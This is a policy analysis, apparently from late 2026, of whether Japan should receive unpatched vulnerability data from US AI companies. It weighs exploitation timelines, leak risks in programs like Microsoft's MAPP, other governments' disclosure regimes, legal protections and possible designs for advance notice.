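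Faster reporting would help the NCO warn others while an attack is still spreading, but the reporting period starts only when the operator notices the attack. At GMO's desktop service, almost eleven weeks passed between the break-in and its discovery, and a same-day reporting rule would not have shortened that time.

Two other instructions were broader. The National Security Secretariat would lead work on rules to reduce risks from suppliers of IT systems and equipment, while the government checked its own systems. Ministers would also continue to study longer-term questions of law and organization. Takaichi again did not mention the cyber response headquarters that the LDP had wanted in the prime minister's office.

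With these measures, the government could learn more about attacks that have begun and the products it relies on. The measures would not reveal flaws that only an AI company has found, so Japan would still need the companies' cooperation even if parliament passed every amendment Takaichi had in mind.

### What the request adds to existing cooperation

The day after the ministers adopted the package, Kuramae and Ito published the last part of their interview with Masaaki Taira. In the headline, Taira says that if something happens, the government can now work closely with US frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Taira was the first minister responsible for cybersecurity under the new system, so he is well placed to know, but he is not a government spokesperson.

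If Taira is right, the government did not need the package to establish contact with the companies. This is plausible, because Katayama had negotiated with them since the spring and some AI companies had offered to help GMO during its crisis. But "if something happens" suggests help in an emergency, while the draft package called for information before publication, which would be most useful before anything had happened. A company might help Japan investigate a major attack but refuse to regularly share details of unpatched flaws.

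The request was also more specific than the calls for cooperation in Project YATA-Shield and the AI Basic Plan, so it was possible to tell later whether officials had achieved their aim.

The request, as reported, left most of the practical terms to negotiation. It set no deadline or minimum severity and did not settle how the data would be used. OpenAI might be able to help without changing its disclosure rules, while Anthropic would have to add a step for governments to its rules or make an exception to them.

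## Should governments receive vulnerability data before a fix exists?

Governments already receive some early warnings about software flaws. In 2010 Microsoft announced a pilot that would give national agencies technical details of flaws in its products just before it released the fixes. Adegbite (2010) explained in *Strengthening the Security Cooperation Program* that governments need the information early because they have to protect their own critical systems and coordinate everyone else's defense. Microsoft's *Information Sharing and Exchange* describes a later service that gives member governments a list of the flaws and the affected software five days before an update. The day before the update, they also get a rating of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft says more than 40 countries and international organizations take part in the wider government program.

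These notices cover Microsoft's own products and go out when the fixes are nearly ready for release. Japan's draft request could cover unfixed flaws in products made by companies outside the arrangement.

### What an operator can do before a patch

Even without a patch, an operator can take precautions such as disconnecting the affected system. In July 2025, attackers were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. In *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organizations to turn on a malware-scanning feature, or else take their internet-facing servers offline until official mitigations arrived. The advice was sensible but came nearly two weeks after the attacks started. Operators with early notice could have taken these precautions before the attacks.

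Early notice also gives operators time to find out which machines run the product, decide who will approve an urgent patch and make sure staff are available. This matters because patching is slow. *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, puts the median time to test and install a fix at about 20 days. The security firm Qualys tracked 52 flaws that attackers had working exploits for, and organizations fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them, according to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*. Attackers had exploits for about half of the 52 before a patch existed, so faster patching alone would not have been enough.

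### How quickly attacks begin

The most widely quoted figure for the time from disclosure to first exploitation is 1.6 days. It appears in Google's *AI Threat Defense*, a 2026 product brochure, which credits it to a project called Zero Day Clock. The project compares the date a flaw entered the public catalog with the date of the first confirmed attack. By its count, the average was 2.3 years for flaws from 2018.

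The 2026 figure is not very stable. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gave an average of 2.4 days in May, based on only 44 flaws, compared with 483 for 2025. By August, Gerlach was quoting an average of minus 23 hours, which would mean attacks typically started before publication.

Part of the fall comes from including a year that has not finished. A 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2028 can't be in the average yet. This can make the average negative, although Gerlach, who accepts that the effect exists, argues that it cannot. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw ten days before publication and another 300 days after it. The average is minus 10 days until the second attack happens and plus 145 days afterwards.

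Jericho (2026), who works on the competing commercial database VulnDB and so has an interest in the matter, raised further problems in *Zero Day Clock*. The project's website defined its main measure in two ways, one ending with a confirmed attack and the other with the release of an exploit. Flaws also often become public before they enter the catalog, so an ordinary flaw attacked between the two dates looks like a zero-day. For 2024, Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB counted 89.

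VulnCheck found a much longer delay in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Among the 495 flaws the company added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication, down from 29%.

The two projects' figures differ so much partly because they group flaws differently. Zero Day Clock groups them by the year in their catalog number, so its 2026 figure leaves out slow attacks. VulnCheck groups them by when it recorded the exploitation, so its median includes old flaws that attackers have only just started using. Operators should prepare for fast cases without assuming they are typical. In one fast case in 2026, attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, according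 to Digital Today.

Attackers never use most flaws. Zero Day Clock estimates that about 1.5% of published flaws have confirmed attacks. Garrity found a similar rate for flaws discovered with AI, 14 out of 1,061. Of 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings, attackers had used one. These rates may rise, since attacks can come years later. But if they are roughly right, a list of 1,000 unpublished flaws would contain only a dozen or so that attackers would use. Japan would need to identify those few, which nobody can reliably do in advance.

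### A worked example

Suppose a Japanese power company runs a product with a serious flaw. The flaw and its patch are published on the same day, and attacks begin 1.6 days later. The company needs 20 days to test and install the patch. If a temporary safeguard exists, such as a traffic filter, the company can install it in five days. The company counts as exposed from the first attack until it has either the safeguard or the patch.

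Now suppose the government warns the company two weeks before publication. The company can install the safeguard immediately. No patch exists yet, but preparation might cut its later installation from 20 days to ten. The five-day and ten-day figures are assumptions for the example.

| Situation | Exposure without notice | Exposure with two weeks' notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard exists | 3.4 days | 0 days | 3.4 |
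| Safeguard exists, but attacks began ten days before publication | 15 days | 1 day | 14 |
| No safeguard, company prepares for the patch | 18.4 days | 8.4 days | 10 |
| No safeguard, company takes 60 days to patch and does not prepare | 58.4 days | 58.4 days | 0 |

Advance notice helps most when attackers already know about the flaw. In the ordinary case, a company with a safeguard needs less than two weeks, and Microsoft's five days would work just as well. Notice doesn't help a company that has no safeguard and doesn't use the extra time.

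The result also depends heavily on when the attacks begin. If they start 80 days after publication, which is VulnCheck's median, all of these companies except the one that attackers had already targeted have patched in time without any warning.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. With two weeks' notice, the company would run its safeguard from nine days before publication until it installed the patch. A traffic filter might cause little trouble, but taking a service offline for a month could do more damage than a possible attack. The company could instead prepare the safeguard and switch it on at publication, but this would not protect it before then from attackers who already knew about the flaw.

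### More recipients and more leaks

Every new recipient could leak the data, and a leak of an unpatched flaw could cause the attacks that the warning was meant to prevent. The best-known test of this risk is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which since 2008 has given security companies advance details of flaws so they can update their products. Most members used to get 24 hours' notice, while a smaller vetted group could get up to two weeks, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

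Microsoft told members about the SharePoint problem on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attacks began as early as 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July that did not fully fix the problem, ProPublica reported. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) blames two groups working for the Chinese state and a third group, based in China, that used the flaws to spread ransomware. Attackers broke into more than 400 organizations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

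The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a member leaked the flaw. A researcher had demonstrated it at a hacking contest in May, and someone else could have found it independently. Microsoft investigated a possible leak from MAPP and then said only that it had several theories about the cause.

Microsoft had suspected members of leaks before. In 2012 it accused a Chinese network security company, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. That makes three suspected leaks in 17 years of monthly updates. The rate is low, but two of the three came before very large attacks, and other leaks may have gone unnoticed.

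Microsoft kept the program but reduced what some members receive. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw. Under Microsoft's current published rules, they get general information six hours before an update. Members with a good record and no such obligation get 24 hours, and experienced members that share data on attacks can get five days. Members must also report which protections they built. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu are still on Microsoft's published member list. One consultant told The Wire China that keeping them in the program was useful because it gave the United States a better view of what China could do.

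Japan could copy several of these rules, including the reports on how members used the data. It also has criminal penalties for anyone who leaks secrets from its new cybersecurity council. Penalties may deter someone from selling a flaw but do less to prevent accidents. In October, a security firm exposed the PHP flaw early by accidentally publishing a video. The most reliable protection is to send less detail, to fewer people, and later.

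### Governments that attack as well as defend

A government can also use a flaw to break into other people's systems. The obvious example is China, which since September 2021 has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The rule covers flaws in a company's own products and in products it uses, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* described several of the restrictions as controversial when the government announced them.

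The industry ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency response team. The team then passes flaws to partner organizations, supposedly so they can protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a Chinese military contractor linked to a major hack of a US health insurer. So after only two handovers, a flaw reported for defense could reach people who attack foreign systems.

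It is harder to show how often this happens. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. It thought the rule was a likely reason, but it had less than a year of data. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules were meant to prevent leaks and expressly supported telling software makers directly, including foreign ones (story carried by Insurance Journal, 2025).

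Another case suggests that the ministry also expects to hear about flaws quickly. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. This was normal coordinated disclosure. The industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it too, according to the Atlantic Council.

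Unlike China's rule, Japan's request is voluntary and aimed at a few foreign companies. But Japanese police and military officers may now use vulnerabilities to break into attackers' servers, so an AI company could reasonably ask whether those officers would see its data.

#### The US equities process

The United States faces the same conflict and has a formal procedure for it, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it for review. Officials from about ten departments and agencies weigh the benefit of having it fixed against its value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. The charter favors disclosure to the maker, but the officials can keep a flaw secret, in which case they have to review that decision every year.

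According to an official report for fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had first reviewed in earlier years. The report does not include the number of flaws the government kept secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share it disclosed.

Keeping flaws secret has caused serious harm before. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools allegedly stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, released in April 2017, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched only the month before. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. The NSA lost its tools despite having a strong interest in protecting them. Governments still want such tools, however. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses a report that urges the United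 States to strengthen its supply of exploits to remain competitive.

The American procedure's charter also lets agencies skip the normal review for flaws covered by agreements with partners, such as confidentiality agreements. A Japanese version would need to close this gap, since almost everything an AI company sent would come under such an agreement.

A simpler solution is for Japan to promise in writing to use the data only for defense and never to ask the AI company to delay reporting a flaw to the software's maker. Japan would not need to decide whether to disclose the flaw, because the company would already be reporting it. The company could not easily check that Japan was using the data only for defense. It could enforce the second promise itself by always telling the maker first and keeping its publication deadline. That would limit how long a flaw was useful for an attack, but it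 would not prevent an attack before the patch.

### Requests from other governments

If a US company gives Japan early data, South Korea, Britain and the EU can ask for the same. The company might find it hard to refuse them, and every extra recipient adds risk. If each government had an independent 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be almost 10% with ten governments and about 33% with 40. The 1% is illustrative, but even a small risk for each member becomes considerable in a program as large as Microsoft's.

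Allies already compete for early access to the models themselves. After reports that the White House had restricted Britain's early access for safety testing, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Vulnerability data would probably cause similar disputes, and the US government might want to decide who receives it.

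A company can handle these requests by publishing conditions that apply to everyone. Microsoft's rule about mandatory reporting is a good example because a company can apply it without judging whether a country is friendly. Japan would do fairly well under such a rule because its new law does not require finders to report flaws to the government. A company could also ask whether a government keeps the data away from its offensive units, which would be a harder test for both Japan and the United States.

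Clear conditions would not remove the leak risk, since many governments might meet them. The company could reduce the risk by sending each government only the flaws in products it uses, though nearly every government would still receive flaws in popular products such as Windows.

### The trust of software makers

Coordinated disclosure depends on software makers and finders trusting each other with secrets. If an AI company told a foreign government about a flaw before the software's maker had a patch, the maker might object and cooperate less, for example by refusing to tell the company when a fix was due. Volunteer maintainers could also end up answering questions from worried officials while dealing with the flaw.

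Software makers have less power here than they may seem to. An AI company doesn't need a maintainer's permission to examine open-source code, and the maintainer benefits from the report. But the AI company can't release the official patch, so losing the maintainer's cooperation would leave users exposed for longer. The company could avoid most of the conflict by asking for the maker's consent, or by telling the maker in advance who will receive the notice and when. An exception would be reasonable for flaws that attackers are already using, because secrecy then protects users much less.

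#### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report a flaw in their products only if they know attackers are exploiting it. The act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and the reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA.

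Several dozen security experts criticized an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to an up-to-date collection of unpatched flaws. They said spies could misuse it, criminals could steal it, and researchers might become less willing to report flaws to makers that had to pass them on. The experts wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks. They also proposed that makers report a flaw only after the public had a way to reduce the risk.

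Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but added safeguards. The national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first gets only general information. These safeguards partly address the criticism about leaks, but they do less to address the experts' fear that a government would use the flaws itself, because the first national team still receives the report.

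The duty was less than two months old when Japan's request became public, so there was little evidence about whether the critics were right. The duty also would not give Europe what Japan wanted from the AI companies, because it applies to a product's maker, and most of the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI find are in other people's products and have no known attacks.

### US legal protection for sharing

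An American company that shares vulnerability data could face lawsuits, for example from a software maker whose customers suffered after a leak. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection. It allows but doesn't require them to share "cyber threat indicators", which include information about security vulnerabilities, for cybersecurity purposes. If they follow its rules, including removing irrelevant personal information, nobody can sue them for the sharing itself.

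The protection covers sharing with the US federal government and with "non-federal entities", such as private companies and US state governments. The act excludes foreign powers from this category, including foreign governments and their components. A report to the NCO would therefore fall outside the act, and a report to IPA probably would too, because IPA is a government agency. The company would have no special immunity for such a report, but that would not make the sharing illegal.

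Two indirect routes might keep the protection. A company could send the data to JPCERT/CC, a private association that may qualify as a non-federal entity unless the Japanese government directs and controls it. The company could also warn Japanese banks or power companies. But if a private recipient passed the data to the NCO, that transfer would probably be unprotected, and a court might look unfavorably on an arrangement designed to get around the exclusion. The company could instead report the flaw to the US government, which could pass it to Japan but would control what Japan learned and when.

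The act has also become unreliable. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods. An extension from early 2026 ran only to 30 September 2026, so the protection for anything a company shared in November depended on a further renewal. Under a contract, Japan could agree not to sue the company and to pay certain costs, but it could not stop an American software maker from suing.

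### Possible designs for Japan

Japan could ask for full technical details of software flaws or for advice on reducing the risk. It could also limit either request to flaws in products that its infrastructure uses.

| Design | What defenders could do | What a leak would give attackers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | Look for break-ins and test their own safeguards | Most of what they need to write an exploit | Very few people could safely hold it |
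| Mitigation advice only | Apply a safeguard and plan for the patch | The product and a hint about where the flaw is | Little use if no safeguard exists |
| Only products in Japanese infrastructure | Depends on the detail sent | Fewer flaws, but in important systems | Somebody has to match flaws to products |

Full detail would be most useful to a small team of specialists, who could work out what an attack looks like in an organization's logs and check whether a proposed filter stops it. Most operators don't have staff who can do this, so sending them the detail would add risk without much benefit. The AI company could do some of this work itself and send Japan only the resulting filter or log pattern, although a skilled attacker could learn a lot from those too.

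Mitigation advice would be enough for most operators, but advice to switch off a feature also shows attackers which feature to examine. Jericho argues that even a vague warning can help attackers more than defenders, because exploit writers can concentrate on the named product while defenders may not know what to protect. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, disagrees to some extent. Under a trial policy, it publicly names the affected product and its maker within a week of reporting a flaw to the maker. SecurityWeek reported that the team expected this to have no effect on attacks.

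Project Zero may be right about products that attackers already examine constantly, such as web browsers. For an obscure industrial controller, the product's name alone could be a valuable clue. The name is also more useful to attackers than it used to be, because a capable AI model lets them search one product for flaws with little effort. So even advice without technical details should go only to operators that run the product.

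Notice could be limited to products used in Japanese infrastructure, which would be easier because Japan already collects product lists from its core operators. However, the AI company would have to know what was on the lists. If Japan shared them in full, a foreign company would know which software Japan's power grid and banks use. If the company instead sent Japan the names of all affected products for officials to match, Japan would receive far more than it needed. A sensible compromise would be for Japan to supply one combined list of products without the operators' names. The company would then report only flaws in those products, and the NCO would work out whom to warn.

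This would leave out hospitals and many other organizations that the reporting law does not cover. Japan could add common products to the list without knowing exactly who used them, but the NCO would then have to warn more people and give more general advice.

The most defensible arrangement would probably be to give governments mitigation advice for listed products about five days before the patch. Like Microsoft's government notices, the advice would come after the maker had prepared a fix, and it would give most of the benefit in the ordinary case above. It would not help with flaws that remain unpatched for months, but a longer warning about those flaws would allow more time for a leak and leave many operators running a costly safeguard for weeks against an attack that might never come.

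Flaws that attackers are already using need a faster procedure. The AI company should tell the software's maker and Japan at once, and give a few Japanese specialists enough detail to search for break-ins. Secrecy offers much less protection once attackers are using a flaw, and earlier notice can shorten the time operators are exposed.

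## Mid-November to December 2026: what companies and governments did next

On 16 November, ten days after Japan's ministers adopted the emergency package, Google offered the country early access to its security tools. Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, announced the offer during a visit to Japan, according to *Google dará a Japón acceso anticipado a su IA avanzada* (Vazquez, 2026). Google executives also explained it in person that day to Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama, according to *Google助日本防禦網攻 承諾培訓百萬資安數位人才* (吳, 2026), which cites the Sankei newspaper.

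Telecompaper reported that the offer covers the AI model Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and the repair tool CodeMender, and is open to government agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators. Google also aims to train a million people in Japan by 2030 to use AI at work and defend against cyberattacks.

All of this is model access or training, not the vulnerability data that the draft package had asked for.

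Google has commercial reasons to prefer offering model access over sharing vulnerability data. A bank that tries Carbon may become a paying customer, whereas sharing a list of unpatched flaws would earn Google nothing and could upset the companies whose products are on it. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell models, so they have much the same incentive.

### What the offer adds

Google was extending a program it had opened in September, according to Vazquez, citing a report by the news site CryptoBriefing. This is probably the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's cyber defense tools. Vazquez found no timetable or technical conditions for the Japanese offer, and no sign that the government had committed any of the package's money to Google.

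The offer was less exclusive than "early access" suggests, because businesses could already buy ordinary Carbon when Kurian announced it. Google launched Carbon on 28 October for a small group of defenders and planned to widen access in stages through Fairwind, according to 男子ハック's *Google、「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。まずサイバー防御担当者向けに提供* (2026). By 10 November it had opened the model to paying developers and businesses, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*. The "for Cyber" version probably allows security work that the ordinary one blocks. If so, the benefit to Japan depends on how much more it allows.

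Price is unlikely to be an obstacle. Google's introductory price for ordinary Carbon was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. 男子ハック, a Japanese technology blog, cites a report that both prices would later double. Google may charge more for the cybersecurity version.

By Google's own figures, Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding vulnerabilities, 71.0% on CWE-bench, which tests fixing them, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests exploiting them. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, but a model that can also write fixes would be useful to a ministry with its own software and few programmers.

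CodeMender helps with the slow work of checking whether a suspected flaw is real. It writes exploits and runs them in isolated environments that the customer manages, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. If an exploit works, the customer knows the flaw needs urgent attention, but also has a working exploit for its own system that it must keep secure.

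Neither tool does much for products whose source code the customer doesn't have, and vulnerability data would help most with those.

### Where the source code goes

Katayama had already met executives of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Tokyo on 24 June. The minister said afterwards that the three megabanks had become eligible to use an advanced Google AI tool, according to Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*. The US government's order against Mythos 5 was still in force at the time. Japan could now compare three American suppliers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

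Katayama thought Google had an advantage because it operates data centers in Japan, so banks would not have to send source code abroad. The financial sector had been very worried about doing that, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. Google's terms also ruled out storing customers' data or using it for training, while some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage. Applying the same terms to the November offer would remove one of the main objections to using a foreign model on sensitive systems.

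It would not protect Japan against another cutoff. The June order against Anthropic applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a model running in a Tokyo data center could be just as vulnerable to a similar order against Google.

On the same day as Google's offer, the Japanese telecommunications group NTT announced its own AI for finding vulnerabilities. It was meant for organizations that do not want to send their source code to an outside company. If NTT's tool doesn't depend on an American model, it could also serve as a fallback when the US government or a US company withdraws access.

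### Google's own findings

Google has vulnerability data that Japan could use, including the flaws its Project Zero team finds in other companies' products. The NCO can already read the team's early public notices without an agreement, but those notices name only the product and its maker.

On 13 November, three days before the offer to Japan, Project Zero said it planned to shorten its disclosure deadlines towards 30 days by 2028, according to Vazquez. Anthropic will adopt a 30-day deadline for serious flaws in January 2027. These changes shorten the notice Japan could gain from a private arrangement to about a month.

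That still leaves plenty of time for the five days' notice that Microsoft gives governments. The shorter deadlines mainly weaken the case for telling governments much earlier, since they would soon learn about the flaw anyway.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improved its filters against misuse. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment.

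The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still give new models to selected defenders, as it did with Mythos in April. This makes membership of the restricted programs more valuable to Japan. A megabank with restricted access might get a new model during the pause, while a hospital or a mid-sized internet company outside the programs would have to wait. Many of the organizations that suffered leaks in October were outside the programs.

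Waiting also helps defenders, because attackers can't use a model that Anthropic hasn't released. How much it helps depends on whether other developers release equally capable models in the meantime.

The pause also makes vulnerability data more important. Anthropic can use an unreleased model to search other people's software, and the longer it withholds the model, the more flaws it may know about that outsiders cannot find. Within a week, Anthropic and OpenAI announced an unusually serious discovery of this kind.

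### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, did not name the affected algorithms, and withheld their methods.

The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

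On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported that the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It too saw no immediate threat.

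Britain therefore heard from the US government as well as from the companies' public statement. If the same practice applied to Japan, the US government would decide what to pass on to the NCO and when, even if the NCO had good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI.

This is only one case, and a weakness in an encryption algorithm differs from an ordinary software flaw because it can affect thousands of products at once and no single maker can fix it. The US government sets many of the cryptographic standards used worldwide, so telling it first was partly like telling the maker. The companies might not tell the US government first about a flaw in a Japanese firewall.

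The US government sets standards, but its NSA also breaks other countries' encryption, so it could have an interest in using a weakness as well as in replacing the affected algorithm. If the companies gave the US government their methods, other governments would have to trust it not to use them during the switch to a new algorithm.

Withholding the methods probably did little harm to defenders. Operators can start moving to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works, and publishing the details would have helped attackers long before most organizations could finish the move. Withholding the names of the algorithms did more harm, because a Japanese bank with hundreds of systems would want to replace the weakest encryption first and couldn't tell from the announcement which that was.

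Even so, other developers now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to look for and that current AI can find them. Bitcoin's price also fell sharply, so a trader who knew about such a warning in advance could make a lot of money, even without technical details. A government that receives these warnings therefore has to guard against insider trading as well as spying.

A few days' private notice would have made little difference to most Japanese operators, because replacing encryption across a large organization takes much longer than installing a patch. The notice would have been more useful to the NCO, which could have prepared advice for ministries and banks and decided which systems should switch first.

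In June, Katayama had wanted most-favored treatment. For a discovery like this one, that would mean a briefing at least as early and as detailed as Britain's. Japan would have to negotiate such a briefing with the US government, regardless of what it agreed with the companies.
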